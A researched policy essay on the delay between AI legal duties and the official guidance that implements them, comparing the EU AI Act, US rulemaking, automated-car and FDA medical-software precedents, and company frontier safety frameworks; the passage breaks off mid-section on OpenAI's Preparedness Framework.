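# Guidance lag in AI regulation and its effect on safety practice

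## What a statute leaves to guidance, and how to measure the delay

Guidance lag is the time between a new legal duty or technical capability and the official document that sets out how to meet the duty in practice. It exists in most regulated industries, and scholars of technology law treat it as part of the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than law. For artificial intelligence, the delay became pressing in 2025, when the European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, began to impose duties on the developers of the most capable models. Legislators wrote each duty in a sentence or two and left the details to officials, independent experts and standards committees, which work to different timetables and produce documents with different degrees of legal force.

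### From a duty to a daily practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". A general-purpose AI model, such as the kind behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks and go into many different products. The Act defines systemic risk as large-scale risk specific to the most capable of these models, and presumes that a model poses it if training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A neighbouring clause requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.

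A company that reads the statute on the day the duty starts still does not know which tests to run, how often to repeat them, what counts as a pass, or who should do the testing.

Legislators left out these details on purpose. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains in its FAQ that the Act specifies the required results and leaves the technical solutions to "industry-driven standards and codes of practice". This was sensible because a list of tests fixed in 2021 would have covered the wrong systems. The Commission's original proposal that year contained no rules for general-purpose models; legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

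Most of the detail on systemic risk now comes from a voluntary code for model developers, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which was completed shortly before the duty began. Companies that sign it must examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They choose their own methods from a list of examples, which range from question sets to "human uplift studies", experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a task. They must complete a full assessment before first making the model available in the EU, and repeat it if their grounds for calling the risk acceptable weaken. For their most capable models, they must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions,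 to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Outside evaluators must take part unless the model is about as safe as one the company has already cleared, or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days.

The standard for deciding whether a model may go on sale ultimately comes from the companies themselves. Each company defines its own risk tiers based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The company then explains why a model in a given tier is acceptable, with an "appropriate" safety margin. The glossary ties "appropriate" to best practice, the state of the art or something better, and it defines best practice as what providers of such models accept as best.

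That may be the most anyone could have written in 2025, because officials had no agreed number to copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies' safety frameworks (their published policies on how they identify, test for and limit severe risks) typically lack the explicit numerical thresholds found in aviation or nuclear power.

### Six kinds of document

The table uses the EU's names because the EU has the fullest set, but most legal systems have close equivalents. Lawyers often call the last four kinds soft law, meaning texts that shape conduct without being directly enforceable.

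| Document | Who writes it | How long it takes | Whom it binds | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | About three years for the AI Act; under eight months for its 2026 amendment | Companies, authorities and courts | An amending statute |
| Binding secondary rule | The Commission; in the US, a federal agency | Roughly one to four years in the US | Companies, authorities and courts, unless a court annuls it | A new rule by the same procedure |
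| Guidance | The Commission | About three months from consultation to publication for the 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models | Neither companies nor courts; the authority bases its enforcement on it | The Commission updates it when it sees a need |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, for the first EU code, with the AI Office as organiser | Just over nine months from first meeting to final text | Signatories, as a commitment; courts are free to differ | The AI Office prompts a review |
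| Harmonised standard | The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC | More than two years | Nobody has to follow it, but authorities must presume that those who do comply | The same bodies revise it |
| FAQ | The authority's staff | No set procedure | Nobody | Staff edit the page |

Politicians who want to amend the AI Act can do so faster than committees have managed to write the standards under it. The Commission proposed a set of changes on 19 November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is dated 8 July 2026.

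Binding secondary rules have a reputation for being slow, but the evidence is mixed. GAO (2026), from Congress's audit office, counts over 2,000 final US regulations a year on average. Before issuing one, an agency must generally publish a proposal and invite public comment, unless it has good cause to skip this. An older GAO study of 16 rules found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found a median of 401 days, and 46.3 percent of the rules it counted took less than a year. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a few very slow rules can pull up an average of 16, and Cato measures from the published proposal, after much of the drafting. Companies waiting for instructions also have to wait through the drafting, so the 401 days understate their wait.

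In the EU, the Commission can often choose whether to write secondary rules. A Portuguese government list, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, classes common specifications, the binding technical rules that can stand in for missing standards, as optional acts. An optional act with no due date cannot be counted as late.

*Article 96* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the Commission to write guidelines on seven subjects but sets a deadline for only one, 1 August 2027. The Commission states that its guidelines on general-purpose models are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A company that departs from them therefore breaks no rule, but it knows in advance that the body with the power to fine it disagrees. The Commission has discretion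 over updates, and guidelines can fall behind the statute. The Commission had already published its guidelines on banned uses of AI when the 2026 amendment added a ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate imagery. The Commission's *AI Act* overview dates that ban to December 2026.

A code of practice under the EU AI Act is less binding than its detail suggests. Signing is optional, and even full adherence is not conclusive proof of compliance. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". However, *Article 56* allowed the Commission to impose binding common rules if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025.

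Harmonised standards carry more weight because a company that follows one is presumed to comply, and the authority must prove otherwise. *Standard Setting*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that a company may instead work from the legal text with the help of books, websites or legal opinions. Few legal departments will like that route. The Commission calls standards "voluntary, but decisive for legal certainty". CEN and CENELEC received the request for standards on high-risk AI systems (those used in listed sensitive areas or as safety parts of regulated products) in May 2023 and missed the August 2025 deadline.

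FAQs deserve more attention than their legal status suggests. In one FAQ, the Commission said that during the first year the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, not as having broken the code. For a company planning its budget, that paragraph mattered as much as most articles of the statute.

### Three intervals

Delay needs a start date and an end date, and the choice of dates decides the answer. The later sections use three intervals:

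- The duty-to-guidance interval runs from the day a duty starts to the day the authority publishes guidance on it. A negative value means that guidance came first.
- The guidance-to-enforcement interval runs from publication to the day the authority can penalise a breach. A positive value is the time companies had to adapt. A negative value means that penalties were possible before anyone had official instructions.
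- The capability-to-guidance interval runs from the appearance of a new capability to the first official text that mentions it. A negative value again means that guidance came first.

"Guidance" in these definitions includes guidelines, codes and standards. Only final texts and interim guidance count, the latter being guidance that an authority issues as provisional but already applies. Drafts do not count, though companies read them closely and may act on them months before the final text appears.

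Two EU cases show why one interval is not enough to measure the delay. The duties on general-purpose models started on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the code to 10 July 2025, so the duty-to-guidance interval is minus 23 days. Enforcement, including fines, began on 2 August 2026, which gave companies 388 days with the code before enforcement. The duty to disclose deepfakes also started on 2 August 2026, and the Commission issued its final guidelines on 20 July, so the interval is similar, at minus 13 days. The law firm Reed Smith told clients that these guidelines and an approved code on labelling gave "meaningfully greater certainty". But companies that did not sign the labelling code had to prove compliance by other means from 2 August, as the Commission warned in its FAQ on signing, so they had less than two weeks with the final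 guidelines.

The lag can be negative even when guidance misses its deadline. Article 56 required the code on general-purpose models by 2 May 2025, which would have given companies 92 days' notice, but the code came out later. The lag also differs between models covered by the same code. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so for them the guidance came more than two years early.

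The capability-to-guidance interval is the hardest to measure. The EU published its code for general-purpose models about 31 months after ChatGPT's release, but the delay is longer if the relevant capability is dated from earlier research. The end date is also hard to fix, because guidance may mention a topic without giving any instruction on it. The 2025 code includes techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents" (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) among its examples of safety measures, but it prescribes no test for such an ecosystem. Where the record allows, it is better to note the dates of both the first mention and the first usable instruction.

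*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper on robots and labour markets, divides the problem differently, into observational lag, which delays recognition of a change, institutional lag, which weakens the response, and distributive lag, which magnifies the consequences of both. The capability-to-guidance interval combines the first two. An authority that did not know about a capability could have the same interval as one that knew but took two years to write guidance, although the first needs better reporting and the second needs faster drafting.

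Dates cannot measure every delay. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the Act's method assumes the properties relevant to compliance can be determined when a system goes on the market. That assumption does not hold for an agent whose behaviour changes afterwards, so a guideline based on it would not fit such an agent even if it were published on time.

### What the delay might do

A long interval does not by itself prove anything about safety. It might have four effects, and more than one can occur at once, because the interval may affect the choice of tests in one way and the pass mark in another.

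Without guidance, practices may stay undefined. Companies under the same duty would then do visibly different things, and the differences would shrink once guidance arrived. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that company frameworks "vary substantially in scope, thresholds, and enforceability". Variation alone is weak evidence, since disagreement among experts about the right threshold would also produce it. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) cites studies and surveys that link legal uncertainty to hesitant investment and uneven readiness to comply. The paper also makes the best case for waiting, arguing that uncertainty within reasonable bounds is necessary because regulators and companies learn what an abstract requirement means by negotiating how to apply it. If they are learning, there should be observable results, such as shared methods that did not exist before.

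Alternatively, company drafts may become the de facto standard, the practice that firms, auditors and regulators treat as the norm although no law prescribes it. This could happen through the European committee that writes AI standards. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), its members come largely from industry, while academics and civil society groups may join but often lack the money or do not know that they can. To establish this effect, one would look for a term or threshold that appeared in a company policy and later in an official document. Both might have taken it from the same outside researchers, so the strongest evidence would be a feature that companies introduced, independent experts criticised, and officials adopted anyway. *AI Agents Under EU Law* says that the first harmonised standards will set readings of the law that later revisions will struggle to reverse. The paper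 treats this as a reason for urgency, but it is just as good a reason not to let a hurried committee copy whatever companies already do.

The third possibility is that official guidance arrives late but still changes practice. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter of the EU code sets a minimum "that goes far beyond current industry practices", but it was assessing the text rather than the code's effect on companies. Evidence of an effect would come from company policies that gained specific elements after July 2025, such as outside evaluation or six-monthly reports, and from a contrast between signatories and companies like Meta that refused to sign. That contrast could mislead, since the companies that signed may already have been the closest to following the code.

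The delay may also make little difference, because companies respond mainly to lawsuits, customers and insurers. Changes in practice would then cluster around court filings, procurement contracts and insurance exclusions, and companies would behave much the same whether or not their country had issued guidance. This effect is the hardest to isolate because lawsuits can themselves rely on guidance. A claimant's lawyer who wants to show that a developer was careless needs a measure of ordinary care, and an official code is an obvious choice. If the complaint cites the code, the lawsuit pushes the company towards a standard set by the guidance, so the publication date still matters.

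## What earlier technologies taught about late rules, 1980 to 2022

The dispute over late rules is older than AI, and most of its arguments come from fights over nuclear power, pollution and car safety. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, stated the problem in its best-known form in 1980. While a technology is young, governments can still change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. He concluded that by the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). By then, companies have built plants, customers have changed their habits, and people who earn a living from the technology will defend it.

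Collingridge thought governments could manage the dilemma by preferring decisions that are easy to reverse, keeping several technical options open, and favouring systems made of many small units over a few huge ones that depend on specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but mostly ignore these remedies. The remedies matter for guidance because official texts also differ in how easily an authority can withdraw them. An agency can quickly withdraw an interim guideline, but a technical standard is much harder to undo once hundreds of companies have certified their products against it.

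The record since 1980 is better than the dilemma would predict. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that regulators often did catch up. They did best where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar. For example, governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road but cleaned them up later, because existing science was enough to work out what exhaust fumes do. Nuclear power and civil aviation also did well, because a small number of competent operators built several layers of protection into their equipment and training before anyone could calculate the risks properly. The article's list of hard cases includes harms with newly discovered causes, risks that depend on how people respond to an invention, and "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". General-purpose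 AI arguably fits all three. The article adds that catching up late only counts as success if the damage done in the meantime is reversible.

### Is the law too slow, or too ignorant?

A second explanation is the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the law. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) argued that legal oversight had not only fallen behind science but had itself slowed down. Marchant's own chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), distinguishes problems left under outdated frameworks from those left with no meaningful oversight.

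Faster drafting solves the pacing problem, in which rules lag behind technology, but not Collingridge's dilemma, with which it is often confused, in which officials don't know a technology's effects while it is still easy to regulate. When officials lack that knowledge, drafting faster produces bad rules sooner. Much of the disagreement about late AI guidance is about whether officials are slow or uninformed at a given moment.

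American lawyers have debated for over thirty years whether the law is slow. Donald Elliott, a law professor, used the word "ossification" for federal rulemaking at a conference in 1990. In a 1992 article, Thomas McGarity argued that since the 1970s courts, Congress and the White House had added so many requirements to notice and comment, the usual procedure of proposing a rule and taking public comments, that agencies either took years to finish a rule or gave up.

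Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, collected all 2,718 rules that the Department of the Interior issued through notice and comment between 1950 and 1990, and compared the years up to 1975 with the supposedly ossified years after. The average time from proposal to final rule differed only slightly between the two periods. The department finished most rules within a year of proposing them, and the vast majority within two. Yackee and Yackee called the evidence for ossification "mixed at best". Earlier work also supported them. According to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), a 1992 study of 150 rules at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

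Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the Yackees had measured only from the published proposal, a weakness that the Cato Institute's count shares. Courts will strike down a rule if the proposal did not foreshadow it or disclose the studies behind it, so agencies do most of the work before publishing anything. Pierce cites a study of ninety EPA rules by Wendy Wagner and two colleagues, in which the stage before the proposal averaged four years and the stage after it a year and a half. If the same ratio held at Interior, a rule that took two years after its proposal would have taken more than seven in total. The ratio may well not hold there, since it comes from contested rules on toxic air pollution and much of any department's output is routine.

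Pierce's better point is that ossification affects only the hundred or so rules a year with large economic stakes. He concedes that agencies issue uncontroversial rules quickly. Nobody has good numbers on the high-stakes rules. Pierce admits that studies of them mostly cover one or a few at a time, and he asks the Yackees to do a proper study. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, later surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies instead, and again found agencies issuing numerous rules.

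AI rules are best compared with other high-stakes rules, because a binding test for dangerous capabilities would draw lawsuits and heavy lobbying. Pierce's six to eight years is therefore a more realistic warning than the Yackees' one or two. Counts of finished rules also leave out those that an agency never started. As an example of what agencies could do without these burdens, Pierce cites the board of steamboat inspectors that Congress set up in 1852. With almost no required procedure and no court review, the board took the measures needed to reduce boiler explosions within five years. Those explosions were visible and easy to count, an advantage that AI regulators lack.

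### When should the detail arrive?

Slowness is only a problem if detailed rules are worth having early, and Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, gave lawyers a way to think about whether they are. A "standard" here is a broadly worded legal test, unlike the technical standards that engineers write. Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. A speed limit is a rule, because drivers know the number before they set off. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides what was unreasonable after the fact. Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more to follow and enforce, since lawyers have to predict what a court will decide and the court then has to work it out.

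Whether a detailed rule is worth writing in advance depends on how often people will use it. Suppose the detail costs an extra amount F to write and saves s in legal advice and enforcement each time someone uses it. The rule is worth writing if n × s is greater than F, where n is the number of times people use it before it goes out of date. This simplified version of Kaplow's argument leaves out mistakes, but it explains why speed limits are worth writing and why a test protocol for one generation of AI models may not be worth a legislature's time. Fast technical change reduces n, and it can also raise F because officials must keep learning before they can write the rules.

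The formula does not account for markets dominated by a few large companies. If an official or judge will later decide what the law requires by looking at what companies normally do, each large company has a reason to choose its practices now to influence that decision. A rule written in advance removes this opportunity, though companies can still lobby over its wording.

Guidance falls between Kaplow's rules and standards. The legislature passes a broad standard, and officials supply the detail before enforcement. Companies get most of the certainty of a rule if the guidance arrives in time, but otherwise face the costs of a standard.

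Marchant and others proposed soft law as the remedy for late rules, since any organisation can write it without waiting for a legislature. He and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, both at Arizona State University, then counted how much of it there was for AI. Their team's 2021 Brookings report, *How soft law is used in AI governance*, identified 634 programmes published between 2001 and 2019 and labelled each with up to 107 variables and themes. About 90 percent dated from 2017 to 2019. Governments had created 36 percent of the programmes, which surprised people who thought of soft law as something companies do to avoid regulation.

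Soft law therefore solved the problem of speed, but it is unclear whether it changed what anyone did, because only about 30 percent of the programmes publicly mentioned any means of enforcement or implementation. The most common themes were education and job losses, transparency, and ethics, and a company could have read many of these documents in 2019 without learning how to test a model. The survey counted texts, so it does not show how many companies followed them. Gutierrez and Marchant argue that soft law depends on giving participants a reason to comply.

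### Why companies follow texts that do not bind them

Agency guidance often has the force that ethics principles lack. US agencies publish far more guidance than regulation, by some estimates twenty to two hundred times as many pages. Guidance is supposed to be a suggestion, but critics have long said that companies have no real choice about following it. *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), by Nicholas Parrillo of Yale Law School, examines whether the critics are right. It draws on interviews with 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017, most lasting 60 to 90 minutes.

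About a quarter of Parrillo's interviewees worked in agencies, nearly half in industry, and a fifth in campaign groups and unions. Of the hundred people outside government, 58 had once been agency officials. The interviewees covered eight fields, including drugs, the environment, aviation and banking. Parrillo found them by asking well-connected people for names and then asking those people for more. This is a sensible way to learn how a system works from the inside, but it can't be used to estimate how common something is, and the study gives no percentage of companies that comply.

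Parrillo found four sources of pressure:

- Some companies need the agency's approval before they can sell anything. The pressure grows with the value of the approval, the uncertainty of getting it, the cost of applying again and the agency's freedom to delay.
- Others deal with an agency that inspects them constantly. They will break some rule eventually, so they follow guidance to build up goodwill.
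- Many employ compliance officers, whose training and careers give them their own reasons to stay on good terms with the regulator.
- Any company may fear an investigation, which can be expensive even for a company that wins.

Drug and device approval at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the clearest case of the first kind. A former senior official gave Parrillo two rules for getting a product approved: find out what the FDA wants, then "do it and don't argue". A trade association official told him that companies seeking approval follow even draft guidance, almost without exception, because it shows the agency's latest thinking. Measures of guidance lag that leave out drafts therefore overstate the delay in fields like this one.

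Guidance has less influence where these pressures are weak. Parrillo's examples include workplace safety at smaller firms and consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates businesses that do not need its permission to operate.

Parrillo also disagreed with the usual explanation for why agencies apply guidance rigidly. Robert Anthony's influential 1992 article had accused officials of deliberately using guidance to impose rules without formal rulemaking. In his summary of the study, Parrillo puts most of the blame on circumstances. If an agency lets one company depart from its guidance, competitors complain and then ask for the same treatment, and staff must find time to assess each request. His remedy is "principled flexibility", in which the agency gives written reasons for each exception and offers it to everyone in the same position. This takes staff time that, he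 admits, many agencies do not have.

### Who fills the gap

When officials leave the details unwritten, whoever writes them gains similar influence. In *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli studied private bodies that write international standards. Two of these, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, account for 85 percent of all international product standards. In many fields one body has no serious competitor, and its standard becomes the global rule as soon as it exists, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011). Using business surveys across several countries and industries, Büthe and Mattli found that influence over these standards depended on whether a country's national standards organisation supplied information early and presented a single position, not on the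 country's economic power.

Guidance lag matters here because whoever produces a workable draft while others are still consulting has a large advantage. An agency that waits gives up some of its say over the rules, even if it never intended to delegate anything.

The reply is that private drafters have the influence because they have the knowledge. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that the facts needed for good detailed rules are scattered among many people and change too quickly for any central authority to collect. A regulator writing a test for a new technology has to ask the companies that built it. Dickinson does not conclude that companies should write the rules. He expects regulators who depend on industry for knowledge to write rules that suit the largest firms, so he thinks early detailed regulation leads to both poorly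 informed rules and capture by industry.

Dickinson argues for waiting because early rules can lock in existing designs, discourage experiments and protect established companies from newcomers. He would leave most of the work to general law and to courts, which decide real disputes with known facts.

This argument is persuasive about statutes that name a specific technology but less so about courts, and one of Dickinson's own examples counts against him. In the 1980s Congress made it a crime to exceed "authorized access" to a computer, a broad phrase that judges were free to develop. Federal appeals courts disagreed about its meaning for decades, until the Supreme Court settled it in 2021 in the case of a man who had looked up a licence plate in a police database for private reasons. Until then, nobody could be sure whether breaking a website's terms of use was a federal crime. Courts also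 cannot rule until someone has been harmed or charged, which is a serious drawback if the harm is large.

Lock-in is a good reason to delay only some kinds of detail. Telling a company which test to run may lock in a bad test, but requiring it to report accidents, keep records or publish its reasoning doesn't commit anyone to a method. Those requirements also give regulators the knowledge that Dickinson says they lack. Two American regulators tried something like each of these approaches.

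### Automated cars: guidance without a gate

US carmakers do not need federal approval before they sell a car. They certify themselves that it meets federal safety standards, and in 2016 those standards contained no test of whether software could drive. A company could put an automated test car on the road wherever state law allowed.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, chose guidance. Its September 2016 policy asked developers to send a letter explaining how they handled fifteen topics, including crash protection, cybersecurity, ethics and the conditions in which the car was designed to operate. A year later, under a new administration, the agency replaced the policy with a shorter version that covered twelve topics, omitting privacy and ethics, and invited companies to publish a "voluntary safety self-assessment". Companies did not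 have to publish one or wait for a response before testing, and NHTSA said it would not approve or reject what they wrote.

Waymo, Google's sister company, published the first voluntary safety self-assessment in October 2017, and General Motors followed in January 2018. By November 2019 there were sixteen, when more than sixty companies held permits to test automated cars in California alone. The contents varied widely, as one would expect, because the guidance listed topics but set no required measurements or pass mark. Some companies described their testing in detail. An investigator at the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate, compared other companies' assessments to marketing brochures.

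The board had looked into the matter because an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The twelve-topic guidance had been out for six months by then, but Uber did not publish a self-assessment until that November. The board found that the safety operator had been looking at her phone and that Uber had supervised its operators poorly. The software had also not been designed to expect pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The guidance covered detecting and responding to objects on the road, but nobody was obliged to follow it and nobody checked whether companies did. The board recommended that NHTSA make the self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them.

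In June 2021 NHTSA instead ordered more than a hundred named manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems or the more common driver-assistance systems, in which a human remains responsible. They had to report the most serious crashes within a day of learning about them or face daily fines. The agency used its existing powers to demand information and so avoided a long rulemaking. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, the paper on robots discussed earlier, counts a delay as over only when a response is substantive, for example when it changes an enforceable obligation. By that test, the self-assessments did not end the delay for automated cars, and the reporting order ended only part of it.

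The first data came out in June 2022. Over roughly ten months, companies had reported 392 crashes with driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas, and 130 with automated driving systems. The data do not include miles driven, so they give no crash rate, and a company whose cars send data home automatically will learn about more crashes than one whose cars do not. Unlike the guidance, the order created a duty to report that NHTSA could enforce. After a car run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports. NHTSA could penalise the omission, and Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay $1.5 million.

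Companies and standards bodies meanwhile developed their own methods. The most influential was the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a private American standard for safety cases, appeared in 2020. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary national programme in which independent assessors would examine companies' safety cases and how they manage safety. The proposal adopted a method that engineers outside the agency had developed while the agency was relying on self-assessment.

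The crash-reporting order stayed in force after the change of government in 2025. An amendment that June gave companies more time to report and no longer required them to report some of the less serious crashes. In September 2025 NHTSA announced plans to rewrite several safety standards that assume a human driver, such as those covering gear displays and windscreen wipers. These changes would remove obstacles for cars without steering wheels but would not set a driving test for software. Almost a decade after the first policy, the federal government had a good way to learn about crashes but no official standard for how safe an automated car must be before it carries passengers.

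### Medical software: a gate without guidance

Makers of most medical software that carries real risk need the FDA's permission before they sell it, and again before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This suits products that change every few years better than machine learning models, which developers can improve by retraining on new data, perhaps several times a year. Each retraining might need a new application, so most companies "locked" the model, keeping it exactly as the FDA had reviewed it.

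In April 2019 the agency published a discussion paper proposing instead that a company describe in its original application which changes it expected to make and how it would make them safely. If the FDA accepted the plan, the company could make those changes without asking again. The paper was explicitly not guidance, and in it the FDA asked for comments on points as basic as which changes belonged in such a plan.

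The FDA took five years and eight months to finalize its guidance on planned changes to machine-learning medical devices, counting from its discussion paper of April 2019. It published an action plan in January 2021 and, that October, a set of principles for good machine-learning practice written with the British and Canadian regulators. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA express power to approve manufacturers' plans for such changes in advance. The draft guidance appeared in spring 2023 and the final version in December 2024.

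Under the finished guidance, a company should do three things. First, it should describe the planned modifications specifically enough for the FDA to check each one. Second, it should set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the data it will use, how it will retrain the model, and the performance an updated version must reach. Third, it should assess the benefits and risks of the changes, singly and together. The company sets the performance thresholds itself, as AI developers do under the EU code. The difference is that FDA reviewers see the thresholds before the product goes on sale and can reject them.

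In February 2020, almost five years before it finished the guidance, the FDA authorised software from Caption Health that helps nurses and others take ultrasound images of the heart. The authorisation included a plan for future changes, so officials were already testing the idea on a real product. If Parrillo's interviewees are right about how companies treat drafts, most applicants would also have been working from the 2023 draft long before it became final.

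This is about the best case for waiting in the record. The agency changed its terminology, gained a clear legal basis and tried the method out before committing itself. Patients had some protection throughout because the old rule still required a company without an accepted plan to leave its model unchanged or come back for permission. But waiting also slowed improvement. A locked model can get worse as hospitals change their scanners or their patients change, and a developer who could have fixed that by retraining had a reason to put it off. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much harm this did, so it would be wrong to assume the wait did none.

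The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with few changes. The method works best when a developer can name the changes in advance and measure the result, as with software that looks for one disease in one kind of scan. It is harder to apply to chatbots. In November 2025 an FDA advisory committee discussed mental-health products that use generative AI, which can produce an unlimited range of replies and may be built on another company's model. The maker of such a product may not know when that model will change, let alone describe the change to the FDA beforehand.

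## Company safety frameworks, written before official guidance, 2023 to 2024

In the summer of 2023, developers of advanced AI were in much the same position as American makers of automated cars: they could release a model without anyone's approval, and no American or European authority had published a test that a dangerous model would fail. In July, the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

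*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists what the companies promised. They would have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, share what they learned with governments and each other, and protect their model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. They would also reward outsiders who found flaws, help users recognise AI-generated images and sound, publish what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. The companies intended the commitments to last only until regulation on the same subjects took effect.

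The commitments took up three pages. A company could keep the first promise with a week of testing or a year, and no test result required it to hold a model back. The July version also covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company could sign without changing anything it was selling.

### The first scaling policies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of a different kind on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a later edition, describes the original as a pledge not to train or release models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The idea came partly from people working with METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. One of them recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the first goal was to make developers work urgently on safeguards.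 If a company's own policy says that a model with capability X is unsafe to train until safeguard Y exists, the company has a strong reason to build Y in time.

The British government was then preparing a summit on AI safety for 1 and 2 November, and encouraged companies to publish their safety policies beforehand. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* came out on 27 October, 38 days after Anthropic's policy. The document took six of its nine recommended processes from the July commitments. The first process it listed was not among those commitments. This was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific safeguards for each, and prepares to pause if the safeguards are not ready.

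This looks like a company draft becoming an official text within weeks, but METR had helped to develop the idea, so officials may have taken it from outside researchers rather than from Anthropic.

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), these two companies and Anthropic were the only signers of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments with detailed policies before governments met in Seoul in May 2024.

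At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to write safety frameworks. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, lists the companies, which include Amazon and China's Zhipu. Each company would set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe what it would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, it would not develop or release the model at all. The companies were to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and publicly explain any later changes to their approach. They would choose their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and no one was assigned to check whether a model had crossed one. The UK government files the commitments under "Guidance" on its website, although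 they had no legal force.

Other companies signed later, and twelve of the eventual twenty signers published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM summarised its existing practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Eight of the twenty signers therefore did not fully keep their promise to publish a framework by a set date, though few commitments are easier to verify.

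### The parts of a framework

Most frameworks have five parts:

- The risk, such as a large cyberattack. The better frameworks describe who would cause the harm and how a model would help them.
- The capability threshold, which is a description of what a model must be able to do before the risk becomes serious.
- The test, usually a set of tasks that staff run on the model, with experts interpreting the results.
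- The safeguard that the company must have in place once a model crosses the threshold. Security measures stop thieves from copying the model, and deployment measures stop customers from misusing it.
- The decision-maker, who reads the results and decides whether training or release goes ahead.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe the threshold and the safeguard as an if-then pair. If a model reaches a given level of capability, the company's protections must reach a matching level. A company can therefore put off expensive safeguards until it needs them, and outsiders know in advance what it will do. That predictability depends on outsiders being able to tell when a model has crossed the threshold.

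### One threshold, from test to consequence

OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold is a useful example because one of the company's models reached it in 2026. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets this threshold.

OpenAI first chooses which risks to track, and it tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. An area qualifies if the possible harm is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and either immediate or impossible to repair. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decides which areas qualify, and this is the first point where it has discretion. For example, it placed nuclear and radiological weapons in a lesser category for further research.

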